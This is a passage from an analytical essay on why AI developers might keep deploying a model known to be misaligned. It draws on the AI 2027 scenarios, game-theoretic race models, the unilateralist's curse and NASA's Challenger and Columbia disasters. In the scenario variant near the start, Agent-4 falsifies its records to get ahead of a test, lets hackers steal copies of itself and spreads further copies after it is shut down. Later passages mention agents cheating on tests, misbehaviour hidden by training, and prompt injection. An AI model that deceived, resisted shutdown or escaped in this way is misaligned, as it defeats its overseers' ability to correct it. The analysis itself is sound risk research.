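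NeuroMorph also discovers that its model had seemed to cheat less often largely because its cheating had become harder to catch. The company removes that model and more than doubles the share of computing power it spends on safety, from 4 to 9 percent. After another round of alignment training, it puts a new model to work inside the company, though it can't rule out that the misalignment has only become subtler. NeuroMorph feels it has no time to make sure because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

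In this version, the memo about Agent-4 leaks, and the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model to test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its own records beforehand and casts doubt on the other model, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It later spreads more copies online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, reject an American offer of computing power and a safer model that would require them to accept inspections. They start by giving Agent-4 minor tasks, and many of the countries using it eventually let it direct drones and missiles. This is the clearest example of open misalignment in either story, because these governments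 know that the United States has judged the system probably misaligned. They use it anyway because they distrust American motives and fear falling behind.

Kokotajlo conceded in his comments on the new story that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the original slowdown ending and that it would probably resist.

The objection is convincing as a prediction that governments would act, but less so as a prediction that they would stop the system. In *AI 2027*, the White House creates the Oversight Committee within weeks, and in one ending the committee votes to keep the system running. A frightened government that takes charge of an AI project also takes over its race with foreign rivals. The incidents OpenAI reported in 2026 are an early real-world test of how people react, though with much less at stake.

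### What evidence would settle the vote

To persuade the reluctant members, evidence would have to rule out an innocent explanation. The interrogations in the slowdown ending do this fairly well, because separate copies tell contradictory lies about the same research and the lies serve an identifiable purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leaders and would be "far more than enough" for most people.

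It would also have to rule out the chief executive's compromise. If members think more training might fix Agent-4, they can vote to continue and still feel they have dealt with the problem. In AI Futures Project's later story, the government concludes in a report that a misaligned model of this kind could probably prevent further training from changing its goals. Developers would then need to train a new model by different methods instead of repairing the old one.

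The members would also need to trust the source of the evidence. Records that the AI could have altered are poor evidence, and so is a competitor's verdict. A strong case might consist of records showing that isolated copies of the AI, which could not alter those records, repeatedly sabotaged ordinary work and did so again after retraining. Outside experts with no stake in the company would have to reproduce the result.

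The committee may not need to demand this much evidence. If its members think keeping a misaligned AI would be nine times as bad as shutting down an aligned one, they should shut the AI down whenever the chance of misalignment is above 10 percent, because at 10 percent the expected losses are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). By that standard, the original memo may already have been enough, and the President's test of "more likely than not" is too lenient toward the AI. A temporary suspension to look for better evidence would be even easier to justify, although one month of it would use up half of OpenBrain's lead.

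Even with perfect evidence about Agent-4, the committee would not know what DeepCent will do. Members who voted to continue because of China could accept every finding and vote the same way again, although they would have to explain how America wins a race by building an AI it does not control. AI companies face a similar problem now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

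In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the two countries make such a deal and spend a decade working cautiously on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Under such an agreement, a committee could suspend a suspect system without handing the lead to a rival.

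## Why a developer that knows the risk may still deploy

In *AI 2027*, the committee members who keep Agent-4 running doubt the evidence against it and fear that China will take the lead. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) includes both in its discussion of why people might deploy an AI that they know or suspect is misaligned.

### Private gain and shared harm

A company that deploys a risky AI keeps the profit, while everyone bears the harm if it goes wrong. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, though he notes that an AI catastrophe, unlike climate change, could quickly kill the people who caused it. Even so, a single deployment may add little to the total risk. If fifty companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, each could consider its own risk small, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 percent.

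Competition makes this worse because safety work takes time away from making a system more capable. A developer that would be careful if its lead were secure may cut corners to keep up, and its rivals may then do the same. Governments can feel this pressure too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. War could add urgent military demand, although *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that war could also make commanders more cautious.

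Developers also differ in their judgment and in how much risk they will take. As more of them become able to build powerful systems, it becomes more likely that at least one is overconfident or reckless.

Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. He thinks somebody would use them anyway in a pandemic or a close election.

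However, he does not expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is "already blatantly failing to behave" as intended, because it would be useless. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats, for example. He worries more about systems that do well in tests and misbehave later. This is a good objection, but it only rules out misbehavior that harms the user more than the work helps. A coding agent that finishes most tasks and occasionally tampers with a test could still be worth using.

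### A race in which every team knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can lead informed developers to take enormous risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

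A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters. If µ is low, a weak team can easily win by skimping on safety.

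Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5. Now one team cuts its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected utility by about 0.01. The extra danger lowers its expected utility by only about 0.005, because it matters only in the half of races that the team would have won anyway.

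So the team cuts its precautions, and its rival has the same reason to do so. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI fails more often. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from cutting precautions further equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. Although both teams knew the odds and would have preferred that both take full precautions, half of all races now end in disaster, and each team's expected utility has fallen to 0.25.

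Teams without any information choose *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could then catch up only by abandoning all precautions.

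The following table gives the chance of disaster, with µ set to 1 in the numerical columns.

| What teams know | Formula | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 67% | 83% | 42% |

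The formulas change when ability matters more. The first formula becomes zero once µ reaches *en*. The second becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] once µ reaches *en* − *e* + 1. The third gains an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ], when µ is greater than *e*. The last column includes this term.

In this model, lower enmity always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely wins in a larger field.

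*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' positions in the race. It adds luck to the model, so the team with the better score is more likely to win but not certain to. Public information is then safer than private information unless small leads decide the race. Rivals can take more care when they learn they are far apart, but they cut corners when they learn they are close.

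### One optimist is enough

Even developers that want only what is best for everyone can deploy a harmful system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the step would do good. Since one member is enough, the step will be taken if the most optimistic member thinks it would do good. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did, because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

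Suppose deploying an AI has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each developer's estimate of this value is −1 plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer deploys if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1.

A single developer makes such an error about 16 percent of the time and correctly holds back the other 84 percent. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841⁵, or about 42 percent, so the chance that at least one deploys is about 58 percent. With ten developers, that chance rises to 82 percent, even though none of them is greedier or more careless than before.

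In the race model, disaster depends on rivalry. If enmity is zero and every team is taking full precautions, no team gains by cutting its own. The unilateralist's curse can occur without rivalry, as long as developers disagree about whether deploying is worth the risk. Removing the prize for coming first would therefore help with racing teams, but it would not stop a developer who sincerely believes the risk is worth taking. Better shared evidence might stop that developer, but racing teams already agree about the danger.

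Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If the five developers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one deploys would fall from 58 to about 41 percent. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16 percent, the same as for a single developer, but all five would deploy whenever one did.

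Another assumption is that each developer naively follows its own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that a sensible developer would ask why nobody else has gone ahead. Its decision matters only if everyone else holds back, and their restraint is evidence that the step is harmful. In one example, fifteen people each judge correctly 75 percent of the time whether publishing a paper would do good. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own judgment, somebody will almost certainly publish it. If they reason strategically, each acts on a favorable judgment only about 15 percent of the time, and the chance that somebody publishes it falls to about 43 percent. If they decided by majority vote, the chance would be under 2 percent.

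Bostrom and colleagues also worked out how cautious a rational actor should be. Under their assumptions, each of four actors should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. In the deployment example, this would cut the chance of a harmful deployment from about 50 percent to 9 percent. They doubt that people usually reason this carefully. A company in a competitive market may also think its rivals are holding back because their systems aren't ready.

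Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by holding a vote or following existing laws. But they admit that history does not clearly support this, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against their proposal. Deference could also suppress warnings. The whistleblower in *AI 2027* leaks the memo about Agent-4 unilaterally, and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to it.

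Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should normally pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI falls into all three categories.

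### What changes when rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 race model choose their safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a pause to a sprint. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

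If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm may hold back because it knows that racing would make its rival race too.

This makes visible misbehavior useful, because it could convince both firms that the risk is high enough for restraint. But they also need to see each other's progress, because a firm that can keep new capabilities secret until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Public information therefore helps more here than in the one-shot race, where nobody can respond to a rival's sprint.

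People may react more to their rivals than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

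Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development, and neither did their general attitude to risk. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and weaker evidence suggests that falling behind also encouraged it. These patterns came from exploratory analyses after the planned hypotheses had failed. Setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about shared harm.

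In the main example in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit that served the labs' joint interests would, by the paper's estimate, stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab followed the limit, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit would be lost.

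These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose the assumed speed. The model shows why a lab might reasonably think that slowing down unilaterally would achieve little, but it cannot establish that real labs race this fast.

In the model, labs would also slow down if they all published their technical findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But if labs only tell rivals how advanced they are, a close race can become more intense.

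### When disaster is worse than losing

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* consider a disaster no worse than losing when enmity is at its maximum, but most people would rather come second than die. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race or pause, and allows catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. If the countries consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they consider it less bad, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a country that is behind will sometimes wait as well. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

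In the earlier worked example, suppose a disaster has a utility of −1 instead of 0. A team that cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99 still gains about 0.01 by winning more often, but it now loses about 0.01 from the added risk of disaster. Neither team gains by lowering its safety level, so both can stay at full safety.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that is already under way. If the first developer's AI causes a catastrophe, the second developer suffers as much as the first, so waiting offers no protection. The harm from a catastrophe, however large, therefore does not affect the decision about when to deploy. On this account, even smaller disasters that serve as warnings would not stop the race, because winning would still be worth as much.

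These models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer can change. If the developer's own precautions determine the risk, a worse disaster gives it a stronger reason to be careful. If a rival will soon deploy something equally dangerous anyway, holding back gives up the prize without reducing the risk. A developer that says "someone else would do it" is therefore making a claim about its rivals that could be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so the developer's own behavior can also help make the claim true.

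*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI, spend billions building it and ask for regulation that would also bind their competitors. In the paper's model, though, rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to doing so.

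### Regulators, customers and reputation

In the 2013 race model, weak precautions harm a team only if they cause a disaster. Real companies can also face fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Carlsmith points out that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in canceled orders. Drug companies also benefit from being first, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep them from doing so.

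A fairly modest penalty would change the result for the two racing teams. Suppose a regulator fined teams for missing precautions, whether or not they won, charging 0.5 for having none and proportionally less for having some. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 would then add a fine of 0.005 to the existing loss of 0.005, which would cancel the gain of 0.01 and make full safety stable again. Open misalignment should make such a penalty easier to apply, because regulators would have visible misbehavior to investigate.

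The regulator would have to act before a catastrophe, since there might be no working court afterward. Tan relies on the threat of liability to deter unsafe deployment in advance, and finds that liability as large as the total harm to both players removes the incentive to deploy at a loss. Sharing enough of the winner's prize with the loser would also remove that incentive.

Concern for its reputation restrains a developer less when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. A customer whose AI agent breaks into another company's computers to finish a job may be satisfied with the result. A developer that uses a misaligned model only for its own research has no customers to lose.

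## Challenger and Columbia as models of how known faults become accepted

Teams in the race models know the odds and take the risk anyway. People can also keep using a faulty system because, over many small decisions, they have stopped seeing the fault as a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own standards. She told Times Higher Education that behavior that looks deviant to outsiders can become normal to the people inside. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, after years of burn damage to shuttle seals. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

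### How burned seals became normal

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and every joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep burning gas from escaping. The second ring backed up the first, and putty shielded both from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

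The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, when the joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol thought the opening would cause no significant problems, and NASA kept the design.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of an O-ring sealing a booster joint. Nobody raised the erosion at the review before the next flight. A year later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the joint's second O-ring might not seal if the first failed, so a single leak could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required critical systems like this joint to survive one failure, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before a launch.

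In February 1984, gas damaged two O-rings on one shuttle flight. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA relied on this margin of about 5 percent when it approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

Vaughan found that NASA repeatedly went through the same steps. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officials formally recorded it, engineers studied the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, they judged new damage against what they had accepted the time before. In 1981 any erosion contradicted the design, but by 1984 erosion worried them only if it might exceed 0.090 inches.

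| Flight | What engineers found afterward | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inches in a first ring | No mention at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two first rings | Flew again, because a ring with a deeper cut had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two joints between segments, and heat had reached a second ring | Called it an acceptable risk, partly because there were two rings |
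| April 1985 | A first ring near the nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second ring lost 0.032 inches | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

The January 1985 decision relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. The April damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this damage should have cast doubt on the same kind of analysis for the joints between segments. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that a weak leak test had probably let a bad ring through, and that NASA had since strengthened the test.

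Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. One of these fixes, a stronger leak test, made the erosion more common. Testers forced air between the rings at higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As they raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol understood the connection but wanted to be sure that every ring could seal.

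The commission's flight table shows O-ring damage or signs of heat on two of the first nine shuttle flights and on 12 of the next 15. Over the same period, NASA went from two flights in 1981 to nine in 1985. Use of the shuttle therefore grew while the fault became more common, and any account of people continuing to deploy openly misaligned AI has to explain the same combination. Vaughan's explanation, in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, is that engineers worked on the problem without rushing because even the worst erosion had not caused a failure.

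Some engineers wanted to fix the seals quickly. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that the failure of a joint between booster segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals, but its members complained of delays and resistance. That December the company asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, though the redesign was unfinished. When the commission investigating the Challenger accident asked the manager who had drafted the request why he did it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

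### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F. The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, was at 53°F, and more soot got past the rings than on any other launch. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared using it as a seal to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. In a bench test at 75°F, a ring lost contact with the moving metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

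On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and that inventing one the night before might delay the launch until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly thought the cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify the danger.

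Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers came back on the line and recommended the launch.

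Before earlier flights, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time his team had slipped into trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." With the burden of proof reversed, every gap in the evidence counted in favor of launching, and the gaps were large because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold.

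The existing data were more informative than the participants realized. They compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been less than half a percent. (The pattern is weaker if damage near the nozzle counts too, since half of the warmer flights then had some.)

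Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The people who worked on the fault knew it well, but by the time the 18-page analysis reached senior officials, it had become one chart that didn't mention temperature.

### Feynman on surviving a risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

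Challenger's final launch followed 24 safe shuttle flights, but this record gave little reason to prefer either the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight or the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. At a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it is almost 100 percent. Two of the first 113 flights killed their crews, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

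Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He also thought the burned rings were themselves evidence of danger, because they weren't designed to burn and nobody fully understood why the damage varied. Officials had noted that a ring eroded by a third of its radius was still well short of failing, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a crack runs a third of the way through a new bridge's beam under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor.

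He found that the standards for the shuttle's main engines had drifted in a similar way. Aviation regulators treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

However, known faults did not become accepted in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and programmers treated each error the group found as serious and traced it to its source. Managers had begun to suggest cutting these tests, but so far the standards had held. The same agency had developed the software under the same budget and schedule, so known faults do not have to become accepted.

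### Foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost another shuttle to a fault it had seen many times. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing, according to the accident board's findings, as reported by Spaceflight Now. Hot gas entered the wing when Columbia reentered the atmosphere, and all seven crew members died.

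NASA's original requirements allowed the shuttle's external tank to shed essentially no debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the agency got used to breaking them. After the first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Foam was seen coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

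The foam that hit Columbia came from a wedge near the point where the shuttle was attached to the tank. Counting Columbia's last flight, this wedge had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA didn't find two of those cases until the board asked it to look through old images.

In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and left 707 dents. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and without it the heat might have burned through. NASA had the Atlantis crew inspect the damage by camera on the second day of the flight. Engineers also discovered the strike on Columbia on the second day, but managers declined to have the crew inspect it or to request pictures from orbit.

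NASA's labels for foam damage changed over the years. After a large piece came off in 1992, one office closed the case as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided the foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA also came to call damage "in-family", meaning within its experience, if it was similar to earlier damage, so a long enough record of foam strikes could make the next one look routine.

In October 2002 the foam wedge lost a piece of about 240 cubic inches, which struck a booster. NASA had classified every earlier known loss from this spot as an anomaly, which had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's. They argued for flying partly on the grounds that foam loss was no more or less likely than before. NASA's safety office estimated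 a 1 percent chance that the same area would shed foam. At the board's rate of 10 percent per flight, the chance of at least one loss in two flights was 19 percent.

The board suspected that pressure on NASA to meet a launch date for a new section of the International Space Station had contributed to the accident. Spaceflight Now reported that the board considered management practices as much a cause as the foam.

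Columbia closely resembles Challenger, but it is not a wholly independent test of Vaughan's theory. Her curriculum vitae lists her as the author of chapter 8 of the board's report, and in *NASA Revisited* (2006) she credits analogy with starting her theory's move from sociology into public debate. Still, the evidence from the pictures, the dents and the changing paperwork does not depend on her theory.

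### Did managers knowingly gamble?

A simpler explanation for Challenger is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to protect the schedule and Thiokol's contract. The commission partly agreed. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the commission as finding that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

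The Field Guide, a guide to safety research, reports that Vaughan worked with the Challenger documents for ten years and concluded that no rules were broken and nobody gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Her conclusion contradicts the explanation the guide calls "amoral calculation", in which people broke rules and knowingly risked lives.

Much of the testimony supports her. The engineers had accepted erosion too, and Boisjoly explained on the conference call why he had been comfortable flying in normal weather. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had told headquarters in a detailed briefing that it was safe to continue. After Thiokol reversed its advice, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

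But the claim that "no rules were broken" goes too far. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the commission found that it had not. Two NASA officials also told investigators that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, although the man who signed it denied this.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader criticism in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, arguing that Vaughan had treated a problem of power as one of culture. His argument is most convincing about the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers had stopped treating the fault as normal and said so, but they were overruled because other people had the authority to decide.

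Normalization probably explains why almost everybody agreed to fly for years, and pressure from above why the launch was approved on the night when they did not agree. Feynman wrote that when engineers could not meet the original criteria in time, people changed the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could go ahead. His account connects the two explanations, because a manager can do this under pressure and sincerely believe the arguments.

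A fine like the one in the race model may deter people who know they are taking a risk, but it has much less effect on people who don't see the risk.

### Applying the idea to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. His concerns include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI that reads the text obeys them. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge such weaknesses, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, daily.dev's summary of the essay. Competition still drives companies to release agents that could wipe a hard drive or damage a database. Companies then mistake the absence of successful attacks for security and skip precautions such as human oversight and limits on what an agent can access.

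The programmer Simon Willison recommended the essay in a blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), and asked whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack caused real economic harm.

The analogy suits computer security well because the field has long-standing rules, such as giving a program only the access it needs, and companies visibly depart from them. In one respect the danger is greater than NASA's, because an attacker, unlike hot gas, may wait until agents control enough money or data to be worth attacking. A year without attacks is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a safe shuttle flight was.

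People have to notice a fault before they can get used to it, so the early signals that OpenAI missed from its own agents in 2026 may reflect poor detection rather than normalization. AI systems may also develop lax norms themselves. In a November 2026 experiment by Sumer Vaid, agents became far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it.

The analogy is weaker for misaligned behavior in general, partly because AI systems can change in response to inspection. Inspection affected the O-rings too, since the leak test damaged the putty around them, but the resulting increase in erosion was visible to anyone who plotted the figures. Training an AI against recorded misbehavior can instead hide the misbehavior that remains, as in Karnofsky's story. NASA kept lowering its standard despite accurate evidence, but an AI developer could be misled even if its standard stayed the same,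 because the evidence had changed.

AI failures are also far more numerous than shuttle failures, which helps in some ways. After 24 shuttle flights without a disaster, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 12 percent per flight. If a coding agent completes a million similar tasks without deleting a database, the same calculation puts the risk below about 3 in a million per task. Developers can measure common faults and test their repairs in a way NASA could not.

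An AI agent's record over a million tasks is weak evidence about how a more capable model with wider access will behave, just as shuttle launches in mild weather were weak evidence about a launch near freezing. Large numbers also make it impossible to discuss every failure. NASA's managers could argue about a single O-ring, but a company whose agent cheats on 1 percent of a million tasks has 10,000 cases and will probably focus on managing the overall rate.

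Finally, AI often has no agreed design standard. NASA's engineers could point out that the O-rings were not supposed to burn and the tank was not supposed to shed foam. AI developers train a model instead of specifying its parts, and although they publish rules for its behavior, they seldom state how much cheating would require them to withdraw it. There may then be no deviance to normalize in Vaughan's sense. Developers will probably compare each model with the previous one instead, so a system that cheats often can pass because its predecessor cheated more. NASA's baseline shifted in this way only after years of reviews and waivers, which left investigators a record of who had accepted what. A developer without a fixed standard can use a shifting baseline from the start, without anyone having to sign a waiver.

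## Microsoft's Tay and Bing Chat: one withdrawn, one kept online

Microsoft has twice released a chatbot that soon began abusing people. In 2016 it withdrew Tay in less than a day, but in 2023 it kept Bing Chat online and gave more users access. Because the same company made both decisions, comparing them may help explain what makes a developer withdraw a chatbot that behaves this way.

### Tay

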